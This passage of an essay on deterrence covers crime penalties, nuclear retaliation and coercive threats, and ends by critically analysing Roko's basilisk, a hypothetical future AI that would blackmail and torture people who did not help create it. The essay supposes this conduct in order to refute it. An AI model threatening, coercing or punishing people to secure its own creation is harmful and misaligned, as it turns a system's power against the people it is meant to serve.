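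The kind of penalty also matters. Gauriot and Wisniewska (2026), in *Sanctions, Evasion, and Deterrence*, studied a large increase in penalties for speeding in Queensland, Australia. Higher fines alone had little effect on reoffending, but combined with extra penalty points they reduced it by 4.6 percentage points. This is evidence that severity can deter, at least where the penalty builds up with each offence. The extra points also led more drivers to evade the penalty by naming someone else as the driver.

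### Swift and certain punishment in Hawaii

If certainty matters most, short punishments that always follow an offence should work better than long ones that rarely do. Steven Alm, a judge in Hawaii, tried this in 2004 with people on probation, many of whom used methamphetamine. Before then, they might miss or fail ten drug tests before their probation officer reported them to the court, which could then send them to prison for years. They knew the test dates weeks ahead and could pass by staying off the drug for three days, but a fifth of the tests still came back positive.

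Alm's HOPE programme began with a warning in open court that every violation would lead to a short stay in jail. Probationers had to telephone a hotline every morning to find out whether they had to take a drug test that day. Anyone who failed went before the judge, usually within 72 hours, and then to jail for a few days before resuming probation.

Angela Hawken and Mark Kleiman evaluated HOPE by randomly assigning 330 people to it and 163 to ordinary probation. After a year, 13 percent of the HOPE group had failed a drug test, compared with 46 percent of the others. Although HOPE was quicker to send people to jail or prison, its participants had spent about half as many days there, because the credible threat of punishment had reduced the need to carry it out.

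Many other places copied the programme, and the US Department of Justice paid for trials in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas. Lattimore, MacKenzie and colleagues (2016), in *Outcome findings from the HOPE demonstration field experiment*, assigned more than 1,500 people at random and rated the sites very good to excellent at following the design. The results were much weaker:

| | Hawaii, HOPE | Hawaii, ordinary probation | Four sites, HOPE | Four sites, ordinary probation |
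|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrested for a new crime | 21% | 47% | 40% | 44% |
| Probation revoked | 7% | 15% | 26% | 22% |

The Hawaiian figures cover 12 months and the others 650 days. The difference in arrests at the four sites could be due to chance, although arrests for property and drug offences fell somewhat. A similar trial in Delaware also found hardly any effect on arrests. *Economic Evaluation of the HOPE Demonstration Field Experiment* (Cowell, Barnosky and colleagues) found that the new programme cost the justice system more than ordinary probation.

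The benefits in Hawaii also shrank with time. After 76 months, 42 percent of the HOPE group and 47 percent of the comparison group had a new arrest, a difference that could be due to chance. But only 13 percent of the HOPE group had returned to prison, against 27 percent of the comparison group. By then, a third of the comparison group had also joined HOPE, which would have narrowed the differences between the groups.

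Nobody has established why the programme did so much better in Hawaii. Kleiman blamed the rigid design of the trials, while Alm blamed departures from his model. Martin, an analyst at the US National Institute of Justice, suggests in *A hopeful approach* that some places limited how long someone could spend in prison after losing probation, which may have weakened the threat behind the short jail stays. Alm also insisted that HOPE had always combined sanctions with treatment and encouragement. Roodman observes that if Alm is right, the trials are even stronger evidence against deterrence working on its own. An addict may fully expect to go to jail and still take the drug, whereas the people in New Jersey who paid their fines had the money to do so.

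### Penalties created after the act

All these threats existed before the offences they were meant to prevent. Most legal systems forbid the state to punish people under criminal laws passed after they acted. The US Constitution bans such laws, and the European Convention on Human Rights also bans penalties heavier than the one that applied at the time of the crime.

The main argument for the ban on retroactive punishment is fairness, because people should be able to find out what the law requires and obey it. Another is that, as Bentham recognised, a penalty nobody could have foreseen cannot have deterred the act. Italy's parliament applied the same reasoning to its 2006 pardon, which covered only crimes committed before 2 May. Parliament announced that date as soon as it began to debate the bill, so that nobody could commit a crime that summer expecting to be pardoned.

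A government might still punish people retroactively to frighten others. But the others would have to guess which acts it will condemn next. If they cannot, avoiding any particular act makes them no safer, and p₀ rises along with p₁.

California's three-strikes law counted convictions from before 1994. American courts accept such laws, though they may look retroactive, because the longer sentence punishes the new crime, and offenders can avoid it by not reoffending.

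Deterrence requires that people foresee punishment, and they can sometimes do so before there is a law. In the Moscow Declaration of 1943, the Allies promised to pursue those guilty of atrocities to the ends of the earth, and warned Germans who had not yet taken part not to join them. The Allies set up the Nuremberg tribunal almost two years later. When defendants there objected that no law had made it a crime to start an aggressive war, the judges replied that the defendants must have known it was wrong and that it would be unjust to leave them unpunished. That reason is retributive, and it would hold even if the prospect of a trial had deterred no one.

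### Distant, unlikely and very severe punishment

In theory, a severe enough penalty can make up for any delay or uncertainty in punishment. In the worked example, if the chance of punishment is 1 percent, the penalty must be above 400 to deter the target. If the punishment is also ten years away, and the target cares 80 percent as much about each year as about the one before, the penalty must be above about 3,700.

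The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), which summarises a 2013 essay by Nagin, reports that even draconian punishment does little to deter criminals who think they are unlikely to be caught. California's threat of life imprisonment had at most a modest effect. The National Academy of Sciences concluded that existing research cannot show whether the death penalty, the most severe punishment, raises homicide rates, lowers them or leaves them unchanged.

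The way people judge small risks may create an exception. Mapping Ignorance's *Crime deterrence* (2017) reports Steven Durlauf and Nagin's argument that people tend to overestimate the likelihood of rare events. If so, even a small increase in a very low perceived risk could have a large effect. This fits the early success of Britain's drink-driving law. It also fits the way that success faded, since drivers could learn from repeated safe journeys that the police seldom stopped anyone. Someone who faces a single punishment many years away couldn't learn from experience in this way, so an exaggerated fear might last longer.

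The Italian, Californian and Florida studies also all followed people who already had a criminal record, and such people may be unusually hard to deter. Someone who worries a great deal about remote punishments is less likely to get a criminal record, so these studies would largely miss the people such a threat deters most.

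## Evidence from threats between states

Nuclear retaliation is the standard real-world example of a punishment that gains the threatener nothing once deterrence has failed, and Kavka and Lewis both wrote with it in mind. If a government has just lost its cities to an all-out nuclear attack, retaliating would not bring back the dead or undo the destruction. It may not even discourage future attackers, as imprisoning a burglar may discourage other burglars, because there may be nobody left to discourage.

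Nuclear retaliation fits that description only in the extreme case. After a smaller attack, retaliation might destroy weapons the enemy had held back, or persuade it to stop. No nuclear-armed state has suffered a nuclear attack, so no government has had to decide whether to retaliate. The available evidence concerns how states have prepared to retaliate and how their opponents have responded to threats.

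### Rational attackers and irrational retaliation

In *Reconciling Rationality with Deterrence* (2004), the political scientist Frank Zagare argued that classical deterrence theory is inconsistent. The theory assumes that a state holds back from attacking because it is rational and fears retaliation, but also that a rational victim would not retaliate. When two nuclear powers deter each other, each is both a possible attacker and a possible victim, so the theorist has to treat the same government as rational when it considers attacking and irrational once it has been attacked. In game-theoretic terms, the classical account relies on a Nash equilibrium that is not subgame perfect.

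Zagare and Marc Kilgour had developed an alternative in which a threat is credible only if the threatener would rather carry it out than back down. This removes the contradiction but leaves open whether any government would prefer to retaliate after an all-out attack.

An older idea avoids the problem because the threat doesn't have to be certain to work. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, argued in 1983 that large nuclear forces deter simply by existing, because no attacker can be sure what would follow an attack. He called this existential deterrence. If p₀ is zero, the condition for deterrence becomes p₁ > G/L. An attacker that would lose 10,000 times as much from retaliation as it could gain by attacking should hold back if it thinks the chance of retaliation is more than one in 10,000.

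In the worked example this threshold was 40 percent. Between nuclear powers it may be so low that almost any suspicion that the defender would retaliate is enough to deter an attack. Deterrence can then work even if the defender is perfectly rational, as long as the attacker isn't certain of that.

This argument seems to prove too much. If such a small chance is enough to deter, a nuclear-armed state should be safe from nearly every provocation. Britain had nuclear weapons in 1982 and Argentina did not, but Argentina still invaded the Falkland Islands. Its leaders presumably thought the chance that Britain would use nuclear weapons over the islands was too small to worry about. It is easier to imagine a government retaliating in rage or confusion when its country is in ruins.

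Accidents also weaken the argument, because a state that thinks its rival might launch by mistake faces some of the danger even if it behaves. In a bad enough crisis, it may think striking first is safer.

### Tripwires, a dead hand and four letters

During the Cold War, many people on both sides of the Atlantic doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war to save Western Europe. Slantchev's (2014) lecture notes, *National Security Strategy*, explain how stationing American troops there was supposed to remove the doubt. The troops were too few to stop the Soviet army, but it could not have invaded without killing many of them. Even an American president who cared little for Europe would have found it hard to accept those deaths calmly. The troops also made it harder for the Soviet Union to advance in steps too small to justify a war.

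The deployments and their purpose are well documented, but their effect is harder to establish. Slantchev states that the troops discouraged Soviet adventures in Europe, but that the method did not work elsewhere. However, the absence of an invasion is weak evidence that the troops deterred one unless Soviet leaders would otherwise have ordered it. Dan Reiter and Paul Poast argued in 2021 that small tripwire forces often fail to deter, because an attacker can overrun them quickly and the soldiers' deaths may not bring their government into the war.

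A government can also try to give up control over whether to retaliate. In 1985, the Soviet Union brought into service a system called Perimeter, which Western writers often call the Dead Hand. The journalist David Hoffman described it in *The Dead Hand* (2009), drawing on interviews with people who had worked on it. In a crisis, the leadership could switch the system on. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the high command, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would fly across the country, transmitting launch orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet planners had considered a fully automatic version but appear to have rejected it.

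Perimeter therefore differed from the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which retaliates without any human decision. But it shared that machine's main defect as a deterrent, because the Soviet government kept it secret and the Western public learned of it only in 1993. Its purpose may instead have been to give Soviet leaders less reason to launch on a warning that might be false, since they knew their forces could retaliate after their deaths. In that case, Perimeter addressed the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate more than its willingness.

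The United States faced the same choice between certainty and safety. Slantchev describes how it kept many of its bombers in the air, ready to head for Soviet targets in a crisis. The bombers were to wait outside Soviet territory and go home unless they were explicitly ordered to attack, because if they had needed an order to turn back, a broken radio could have started a war. This made an accidental war less likely, but it left the decision to a person who might see no point in retaliating.

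Each new British prime minister writes instructions for what the country's four nuclear-armed submarines should do if an attack destroys the government and the prime minister is dead. The instructions go in four identical letters, one for each submarine, and the commander is to open the letter only after such an attack. When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unopened, so the public never learns what they said. The options reportedly include retaliating, not retaliating, leaving the decision to the commander and putting the submarine under an ally's command.

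A few politicians have said what they would have done. James Callaghan, prime minister from 1976 to 1979, told the historian Peter Hennessy that he would have used the weapons if he had thought it necessary, but could never have forgiven himself if he had survived. Denis Healey, who was to make the decision if Harold Wilson was dead or out of reach, said that he would not have retaliated.

A prime minister writing the letters is asked to form the kind of conditional intention that Kavka thought a rational and good person could not form. Kavka's opponent, however, could see through a bluff. Britain's enemies can't read the letters, so a prime minister who thinks retaliation pointless can forbid it in writing without weakening the threat, provided he keeps quiet about it.

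### Whether nuclear weapons help a state get its way

If a slight chance of nuclear attack were enough to change a target's behaviour, states with nuclear weapons should find it easier to get their demands met. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) tested this in *Standoffs*, a chapter of their book on nuclear coercion, using 210 compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001. Several states made some of the threats jointly, so there were 242 pairs of challenger and target. The challenger had nuclear weapons in 49 of these pairs. A threat counted as a success only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force.

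| Comparison | Success with the nuclear advantage | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger has nuclear weapons | 20% | 32% |
| Challenger has them and target does not | 16% | 33% |
| Challenger has them, allowing for other factors | 29% | 41% |
| The same, against targets without nuclear weapons | 24% | 40% |

The last two rows are estimates from statistical models that account for factors such as the stakes and the balance of conventional forces. The difference in the third row could easily be due to chance, so the results do not show that nuclear weapons make demands less effective, but they give little support to the idea that nuclear weapons help. The size of the arsenal made no difference either.

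Some threats failed even though the target had no nuclear weapons and could have given in without much harm to its security. In 1968 North Korea refused to release the crew of the USS *Pueblo*, an American spy ship, and in 1979 Iran refused to release the hostages in the American embassy.

Sechser and Fuhrmann think these threats lack credibility because the challenger's survival is rarely at stake. A state that used nuclear weapons to win territory might ruin it, and could expect sanctions, isolation and new enemies. Schelling's answer would be to raise the risk of war step by step. But challengers with nuclear weapons staged shows of force about as often as other challengers did, in 78 percent of cases compared with 74 percent. Leaders seem to dislike losing control too much to use brinkmanship often.

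Other researchers have reached the opposite conclusion. Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal found in 2009 that a state with nuclear weapons is more likely to prevail over one without them. Matthew Kroenig found in 2013 that, among nuclear powers, the one with more weapons tends to win. Both studies used a well-known database of international crises, but Sechser and Fuhrmann object that about 85 percent of its cases contain no coercive threat. For instance, it lists the 1964 rescue of hostages in the Congo as an American victory and a Soviet defeat because the Soviet Union had publicly denounced the operation, even though the United States had demanded nothing of the Soviet Union.

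### The threats nobody sees

Historians can't always tell whether a threat deterred an attack or nobody was planning one, because in both cases no attack happens. The long peace between nuclear powers is consistent with either explanation.

Compellent threats leave better records, but the recorded ones are not a random sample, because states choose when to make a demand and how much to ask for. A post on Duck of Minerva, a political science blog, gives a hypothetical example in which strong states demand 90 percent of whatever is in dispute and weak states demand 30 percent. If targets accept half the demands of each kind, both groups have the same success rate, but strong states get 45 percent on average and weak states get 15 percent. By the same reasoning, nuclear weapons could help a state get more even if its threats fail as often as other states' threats do.

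Nuclear states might also save their threats for the hardest disputes, or get their way without threatening. Sechser and Fuhrmann checked for both possibilities. They classed disputes over territory or a country's leadership as high-stakes. These made up 51 percent of the demands by nuclear challengers and 72 percent of those by non-nuclear challengers. Nuclear challengers had no consistent advantage whether the stakes were high or low. A model that also estimated how likely a state was to make a threat gave similar results.

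These checks make it less likely that selection explains the whole finding, but they don't account for the size of the demands. Beardsley raised another problem in H-Diplo's *Roundtable XI-15*, a set of reviews of the book. States with dangerous neighbours or large ambitions are more likely to build nuclear weapons, and they may also get into disputes that are harder to win.

In the most recent contribution, *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, Downes and Glaser (2026) argue that both camps have been studying the wrong cases. They count only demands backed by an open or implied threat to use nuclear weapons, not every demand made by a state that owns them. In a 2024 draft, *Compelling with the Bomb*, they found only ten such threats since 1945, two of which barely qualified. Three of the ten plausibly succeeded: the American threat to Japan in 1945, the American threat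 over Cuba in 1962 and the second of two Soviet threats to China in 1969.

Downes and Glaser divide the cases by whether the target expected the nuclear threat. A target that expects one can back out early. If it stays, it probably cares deeply about the dispute, so the two sides are fairly evenly matched and their weapons no longer predict who will win. The result then depends on what each side learns about the other during the crisis. A target taken by surprise has not taken the nuclear balance into account, and may give in when it suddenly has to. Japan is their main example.

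The 30 percent success rate is close to the 32 percent for challengers without nuclear weapons, but with only ten cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. Japan is also a doubtful example of a successful threat, because the United States had already destroyed Hiroshima, and historians still argue over whether the bombs or the Soviet declaration of war did more to bring about the surrender. Simulated crises with human or language-model players can supply more cases, but no real cities are at risk in them.

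### Whether anyone remembers who backed down

The chain store fought early entrants to deter later ones, and governments often give the same reason for fighting over places that matter little to them. Daryl Press, an American political scientist, argued in *Calculating Credibility* (2005) that this reasoning is mistaken. He found that leaders in a crisis judge a threat by whether the other side has the power to carry it out and enough at stake to want to.

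Press's evidence comes from government records. Although Britain and France repeatedly gave way to Germany in the 1930s, he found that German leaders believed their threats when the military balance favoured the Allies and dismissed them once it favoured Germany. His doctoral thesis, *What causes credibility* (2001), examined how American and British officials judged Soviet threats over Berlin and Cuba between 1958 and 1962. The Soviet Union repeatedly backed down from its threats, yet these officials took them more seriously as Soviet power grew. The officials still worried constantly about their own reputation.

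*Revisiting Reputation* (Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, 2015) argues that Press looked for evidence of reputation in the wrong place. When a state backs down, others learn that it cares little about that kind of issue, or that it expects fighting to hurt it badly. By the next crisis, this is already part of how they see its interests, so they may not mention the earlier episode. Past conduct should also matter most before a crisis, when a rival is deciding whether to start one.

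The Falklands are one example. Before the invasion, Argentina's foreign minister reasoned that Britain had always chosen to negotiate over colonial questions since the Suez crisis of 1956, and so would not fight for the islands. He was wrong, and Britain sent a fleet and retook them. A historian who read only the records from after the invasion would have missed this reasoning.

To test the idea more widely, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo used records of 2,332 militarised disputes between 1816 and 2001. They counted a state as having backed down if it yielded without using force, and assumed that the memory would fade over ten years. They found that:

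- a state that had backed down in the previous year was more than twice as likely to face a new challenge as one that had not done so for ten years;
- when they left out the rival to which the state had yielded, the increase in risk was about 60 percent, so onlookers seem to have drawn conclusions too;
- a state that had not won a fight in the past ten years was 50 percent more likely to face a challenge than one that had won the year before;
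- a state that had yielded over territory was more than 15 times as likely to face a new territorial challenge, while yielding over other matters had no clear effect on such challenges;
- a change of leader did not wipe the record clean.

Weak or quarrelsome states might back down more often and also be challenged more often, which would produce the same pattern even if reputation had no effect. The study controls for military strength and the number of disputes a state had recently been in, and its main result also holds when the same pairs of states are compared over time. It still can't rule out a decline that other states noticed but the study didn't measure. There were also only about 12 or 13 disputes a year worldwide, so even a doubled risk of a challenge from any particular country is usually small.

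The two sets of findings conflict less than the dispute over them suggests. Soviet threats could become more believable because Soviet power was growing fast, even if each retreat did some damage to Soviet credibility. Reputation also seems to carry over best between similar disputes, a much narrower claim than Schelling's view that giving way in one part of the world invites challenges everywhere. A similar effect appears inside states. *What American Credibility Myth?*, an article in War on the Rocks, reports that governments that concede to one separatist group are more likely to face challenges from others.

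A state can therefore gain by carrying out a threat that has failed to deter, as the reputation models predict. But it gains this way only if it survives and faces later rivals, so reputation does not help explain why anyone should expect retaliation after an all-out nuclear attack.

### The expectation of revenge

McDermott and colleagues (2017), in *‘Blunt Not the Heart, Enrage It’*, argue that victims retaliate because they want the attacker to suffer, without asking whether it will do any good. On their account, people expect others to retaliate because they recognise this desire in themselves, and evolution favoured the desire because it deterred attackers.

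This argument applies Frank's theory of anger to nuclear war, except that McDermott and colleagues expect a nuclear attack to provoke hatred rather than anger. In their account, anger leads to measured retaliation and leaves room for a settlement, while hatred leads people to seek the enemy's destruction. They cite an experiment on the Arab-Israeli conflict in which making people angry increased their support for compromise in negotiations, while making them feel hatred reduced it.

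The theory would resolve the inconsistency Zagare identified, because a government that wants revenge badly enough prefers to retaliate. It also explains why tripwires use soldiers. Their deaths would give their country a reason to want revenge, which the loss of an ally's territory might not.

The evidence that people desire revenge is much stronger than the evidence that this desire plays a role in nuclear deterrence. The article brings together other people's research, including studies in which the brain's reward centres became active when people considered retaliating. But those studies, and laboratory experiments in which people pay a few coins to punish a cheat, are weak evidence about whether leaders would launch missiles. McDermott and colleagues' crucial claim is that adversaries find nuclear retaliation credible because they expect revenge. They support it largely by observing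 that few people doubt retaliation would come. They also point to the peace between the great powers, which has several other possible explanations.

Healey's answer shows that at least one person close to the decision did not feel, or did not expect to feel, bound to take revenge. McDermott and colleagues consider devices such as the Dead Hand psychologically unnecessary, since people would retaliate anyway. But a government can't retaliate if the first strike has killed its leaders and cut its communications, so the Soviet Union had a reason to build Perimeter even if its leaders would have wanted revenge.

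A weaker version of the theory is easier to accept. If existential deterrence is right, an attacker only has to suspect, to be deterred, that a president, a general or a submarine commander who has just lost his family might be angry enough to launch. It doesn't have to believe that revenge is certain or that everyone wants it. The suspicion is reasonable, and no declaration of rational intentions could entirely remove it.

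Hatred does less to encourage restraint, since a state that believes its enemy wants to destroy it whatever it does has little reason to hold back. McDermott and colleagues warn that governments may mistake an angry opponent for a hateful one and miss the chance of a settlement. In the mathematical model of *The Paradoxes of Revenge in Conflicts* (2008), however, two factions that both want revenge may fight less than two that do not, because each holds back for fear of later retaliation.

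## The argument that a future AI would punish those who did not help create it

A submarine commander who might want revenge already exists when an enemy decides whether to attack. In Roko's basilisk, people are supposed to fear an AI that does not exist when they decide whether to help create it, may never exist, and has sent them no message.

### What Roko argued

On 23 July 2010 Roko Mijic, under the name Roko, posted the argument on LessWrong, a community blog that Yudkowsky had founded the year before. It concerned Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal for a safe AI that would act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would collectively want if they knew more and had thought harder. Roko suggested that such an AI might punish people who had known about threats to humanity's survival but had not given all their disposable income to reducing them.

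His post was dense, and he continued the argument in the comments. It can be reconstructed as eight premises:

1. Someone will eventually build an AI with overwhelming power that does what is best for humanity as a whole.
2. People die every day that it could have saved, so it would want to have existed sooner.
3. Some people alive now know this, and could bring the date forward by giving more money.
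4. They would give more if they expected the AI to punish those who held back.
5. They can predict what the AI will do, because they know its aims and how it makes decisions.
6. The AI chooses policies instead of single acts, so it will carry out a useless punishment if having that policy made people give more.
7. It will be able to punish these people, or simulated copies of them whose suffering they regard as their own.
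8. It will accept the suffering of a few as the price of saving many.

It follows that the AI would punish people who knew about it but did not give enough to help create it. People who never thought about such an AI would be safe, because the prospect of punishment could not have influenced them. Roko believed that worrying about the danger made it worse, since the AI would have most to gain from threatening people who would respond.

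The second premise makes even small contributions valuable. About 150,000 people die every day. If the AI could prevent all those deaths, creating it one minute sooner would save about 100 lives, so it might have reason to threaten even a minor donor.

Roko wanted people to avoid building this AI, not to obey it. When a commenter objected that threats of torture would produce an angry mob instead of donations, he replied, "Right, and I am on the side of the mob with pitchforks." He proposed giving the AI a different goal that would prevent it from punishing people who were trying to reduce the danger. He suggested that, in the meantime, worried donors buy a lottery ticket and resolve to give away the winnings, on the theory that they would win in some branch of a quantum universe.

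Later accounts often reversed Roko's purpose. *Roko's basilisk*, a wiki article critical of LessWrong, compares the argument to Pascal's wager and says it suggests that people should support such projects, although it also notes that he was pointing out a possible flaw in Yudkowsky's plan. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, a LessWrong post, explains that the reversal is a logical mistake because someone who accepts that this AI would torture people who didn't help can conclude either that they should help or that nobody should build it. The post adds that critics never cite an example of anyone using the argument to raise money.

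### Alice reads Bob's code

A simpler case shows how an agent could influence someone who lived before it. Alice lives first and Bob much later. Bob's program makes him do things Alice likes if she left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she did not. Alice has an exact copy of the program and is certain that Bob will one day exist. She reads the program, sees how he will respond to either choice, and leaves him the money.

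If Bob followed causal decision theory, Alice could see from his code that he would regard her choice as settled and would not waste resources on punishing her, so she would keep her money. A policy-choosing Bob can treat Alice's reading of his code as another run of his own decision procedure, like the second copy of the program in the prisoner's dilemma. She will have predicted whatever he decides, so he gets the money by deciding to punish her if she refuses to pay.

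The threat works because Alice has Bob's code, can work out what it will do, and knows that Bob will exist rather than some other agent with different demands. Nobody today has the code of a future superintelligent AI. People have only general arguments about what such an AI might want.

### What could give the AI a motive

LessWrong commenters objected in 2010 that the AI would gain nothing by carrying out the threat. Once it exists, punishing people can't bring its creation forward. Punishment would take resources that the AI could use for its other aims, and a benevolent AI would also count people's suffering as a loss. The AI is in the same position as the threatener in the worked example after an offence, when there is no one left to deter. The objection succeeds unless the AI has some other motive to punish.

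The AI might punish past inaction to build a reputation. It would then need later targets who could help or hinder it, and they would have to hear about the punishment and expect the same treatment. Roko's AI is so powerful that it should have little to fear from anyone. A weaker AI might have opponents to frighten, but it would do better to punish the people obstructing it at the time, since it wants to stop what they are doing, whereas the failure to create it cannot be repeated once it exists. Like other retroactive penalties, the punishment might even backfire by raising p₀. If the AI punished simulated copies in private, it would build no reputation.

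A retributive AI could punish people without expecting any future benefit. But its desire to see offenders suffer would have to outweigh what it lost by punishing them, and it would have to regard failing to donate as an offence. The AI Roko imagined has neither attitude. Roko described its punishments as unjust and thought it would inflict them because it was utilitarian. A retributivist like Kant would object that most of the people it punished had broken no law.

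Many of the people such an AI would punish would have had little influence on whether it was created. The science-fiction writer Charles Stross, whom *Roko's basilisk* cites, points out that a superintelligent AI may emerge from a much simpler one through many rounds of improvement. People living now would then be only its remote ancestors. He compares blaming them to punishing Hitler's great-great-grandmother for having children.

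A vengeful AI might instead resent having been created, in which case the people who helped to create it would have the most to fear. In Harlan Ellison's story *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream*, a supercomputer blames humanity for its tormented existence. It kills everyone except five people, whom it keeps alive to torture.

The AI's builders could give it a motive by programming it to punish. Slate Star Codex's *The Hour I First Believed* (2018) illustrates why a designer might want an AI to act against its interests when the time comes. In its example, God tosses a coin, it lands heads, and he asks you for $5. Had it landed tails, he would have given you $1 million, but only if you were the sort of person who would pay after heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying gains you nothing. Yet a designer whose AI might face this offer would probably want to program it to pay, because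 only an AI that would pay after heads gets the million after tails.

The designer in this example writes the program before God tosses the coin. To influence people in the same way, the builders of a punishing AI would have to announce their plan while they still needed help. They would also have to convince people that they would succeed and that neither they nor the AI would later cancel the punishment. This would be an ordinary threat made by living people and carried out by a machine, and would not depend on any unusual decision theory.

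The builders' threat would also have a credibility problem, because by the time the AI was nearly finished, they would already have all the help they needed. They would gain nothing by leaving the punishment in, and they might not want to live under a machine that tortured their neighbours. According to *Roko's basilisk*, Yudkowsky wrote that if he had expected a particular design to behave like this, "I would just build a different AI instead".

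People might still build such an AI out of fear of one another, if each helped because he expected the others to finish it. One LessWrong commenter replied that they would first have to settle on a punishing AI rather than any other kind. It would be hard to get many people to coordinate on an outcome that threatened them all.

Roko himself relied on the AI's decision theory to supply a motive. This works only if the AI applies a policy-choosing theory to events that took place before it existed, and an AI that began with causal decision theory might never do so. It would have reason to become an agent that keeps its commitments, because this would help it in later dealings. But by its original theory, the change could not affect the past, so it would have no reason to start punishing people for what they had already done. Someone worried about the basilisk answered on LessWrong that the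 AI might learn a policy-choosing theory before it became superintelligent, and then have no reason to give it up. That is possible, but the AI could also learn about the theory without adopting it.

The AI's motive to punish also depends on which type of policy-choosing theory it follows. Under timeless decision theory, Roko's AI would take into account that it exists and that certain people did not help, and it is hard to see what punishing them could then improve. An updateless AI has a clearer motive because it chooses its policy as if it did not yet know these facts.

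Even an updateless AI would punish people only if a policy of punishment led to its being created sooner overall. Some people might give more out of fear. Others, like Roko, would try to prevent anyone from building the AI, or would avoid the whole field. An AI that cared about being created early would have to weigh the extra donations against the opposition and avoidance, which might well have the larger effect.

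### An AI that would rather be believed

Yudkowsky set out his own objections in a Reddit thread in 2014. He granted that the argument might survive the objection that punishment would be useless by then, because decision theories that allow cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma also cast doubt on that objection. But he argued that the AI would do best if people believed the threat and helped, and it then saved resources by punishing nobody.

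The same problem arises in a prisoner's dilemma between two agents who model each other. Each would like to defect while the other expects it to cooperate. To rule this out, each needs very detailed knowledge of the other. Yudkowsky thought two AIs might manage this if both were strongly motivated to cooperate. He did not think any human, including himself, knew enough to be open to this kind of blackmail, even if they were trying to be.

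His point can be put in the same form as the condition for deterrence. Let h₁ be the chance that a person helps if the AI really will punish, and h₀ the chance that the same person helps if it really won't. A policy-choosing AI gains from punishing only in proportion to

h₁ − h₀.

If people can't tell an AI that will punish from one that only seems likely to, they are equally likely to help in either case, so punishment is a pure loss. This is true even if everyone is terrified, because their fear depends on the argument they have read and not on what the AI will do.

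The main reply on the forums is that a person doesn't need a detailed model of the AI, only an understanding of the part of its reasoning that bears on punishment, which may be simple. One contributor compared this to predicting that a chess program will value a queen above a pawn without being able to predict its moves. If the argument for punishing is sound, a superintelligent AI should find it too.

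But people can make that prediction about the chess program because they know the rules of chess and what the program is trying to achieve. They know nothing comparable about an AI that nobody has designed. Even if they find an argument for punishing, they can't predict that the AI will punish unless they also know that it won't find a better argument against it, such as the effect on people who refuse or the danger of provoking other AIs. Yudkowsky's critics are right that this might take less than a complete model of the AI, but nobody has shown that they know enough.

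Yudkowsky added that he knew of further obstacles but would not describe them, in case someone found a way round them. Nobody can assess objections he has not published, so they add little to the case.

### Refusing every such threat

In 2010 Yudkowsky also proposed that targets should accept any mutually beneficial bargain of this kind and ignore all blackmail. A policy of refusal protected the victim of mechanical blackmail only because the blackmailer adapted to it.

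*Roko's basilisk* argues that refusal is safe even if the AI cannot predict it. If the AI can simulate you accurately, it will see that you refuse and leave you alone. If it can't, the simulation is too unlike you for its suffering to be yours. But this argument covers only the punishment of copies. If you are still alive when the AI arrives, it could make you suffer no matter how poorly it had predicted your behaviour.

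The AI may also be unable to tell refusers from everyone else. In the worked example, a policy of punishing every offender is worthwhile as long as the people it cannot influence make up less than two thirds of the total. A refuser's safety then depends partly on how many others refuse. If most people would ignore the threat, as seems likely, the AI has little to gain by making it.

Some people on LessWrong worry that it is too late for them to refuse because they have already thought about the argument in detail. But an AI seeking help would care about what a person eventually does, and someone who has only thought about the threat has not yet given in to it. As in a commitment race, one policy can take priority over another even if it was adopted later.

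Another contributor argued that he might have to give in even if the probability of punishment was only 1 percent, because the punishment would be so severe. The usual answer is that giving in to one extortionist attracts others. This is a good reason to adopt a policy of refusal, but it may not satisfy someone who believes that a particular punisher is already certain to exist. Although nobody has sent him a demand, he is otherwise in the position of Schwarz's blackmail victim, who has received one and is told that people like him rarely do.

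### A threat that nobody has sent

In Schelling's account, a threatener has to commit to the punishment before the target chooses and make sure that the target knows. Roko's AI cannot commit itself now because it does not exist. Its builders could commit it in advance, but they would have to tell people. Otherwise, people have no commitment to rely on and can only predict what policy some future agent will follow.

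A message would normally also tell the target who was making the threat, but here the target has to imagine the threatener. Mitchell Porter, a LessWrong contributor whom *Roko's basilisk* quotes, parodied this with an AI called Egbert, which will torture puppies unless Tom Carmody of New York buys the complete works of the writer Robert Sheckley. Tom and Egbert never meet. Tom happens to imagine an AI with exactly those wishes, and Egbert has chosen to simulate a man who happens to imagine it. Which books Tom buys therefore depends on which AI he happens to imagine.

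The demand is also unclear. Roko's version requires people to give all their disposable income to protecting humanity, while later versions require them to speed up the arrival of whatever AI is coming. Someone who pays for research into the dangers of AI may obey the first demand but break the second, if the research delays the AI. Roko also did not say how much giving would be enough. He suggested that the AI might punish the least generous half of the people trying to help, in which case half of them would suffer however much they all gave.

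Finally, punishment has to depend on whether the target obeys. The AI would need to know what each person did, perhaps long after the evidence had disappeared. If it couldn't tell helpers from others, p₁ and p₀ would be equal, as they are for a voter with a secret ballot. People would also have to trust it to spare those who helped. It would lose nothing by sparing them, but people have little reason to expect restraint from an AI that tortures others for giving too little money.

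If the targets have died, the AI can punish only copies of them. Some LessWrong writers regard an accurate copy of a person as the same person. People who disagree would see this as a threat to harm someone else. They may still care about that a good deal, but the argument became famous for the threat of personal torment.

### Rival AIs and an AI that may never exist

Yudkowsky pointed out in the original discussion that it was just as reasonable to imagine an AI with the opposite policy. Suppose AI A punishes everyone who did not help create it, and AI B punishes everyone who helped A. Helping A then avoids punishment if A is built but brings it if B is built. In 2020 Roko compared his argument to Pascal's wager and said that both had this problem. Pascal argued that people should believe in God because they might otherwise lose an eternal reward, but a different god might punish those who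 believed for that reason.

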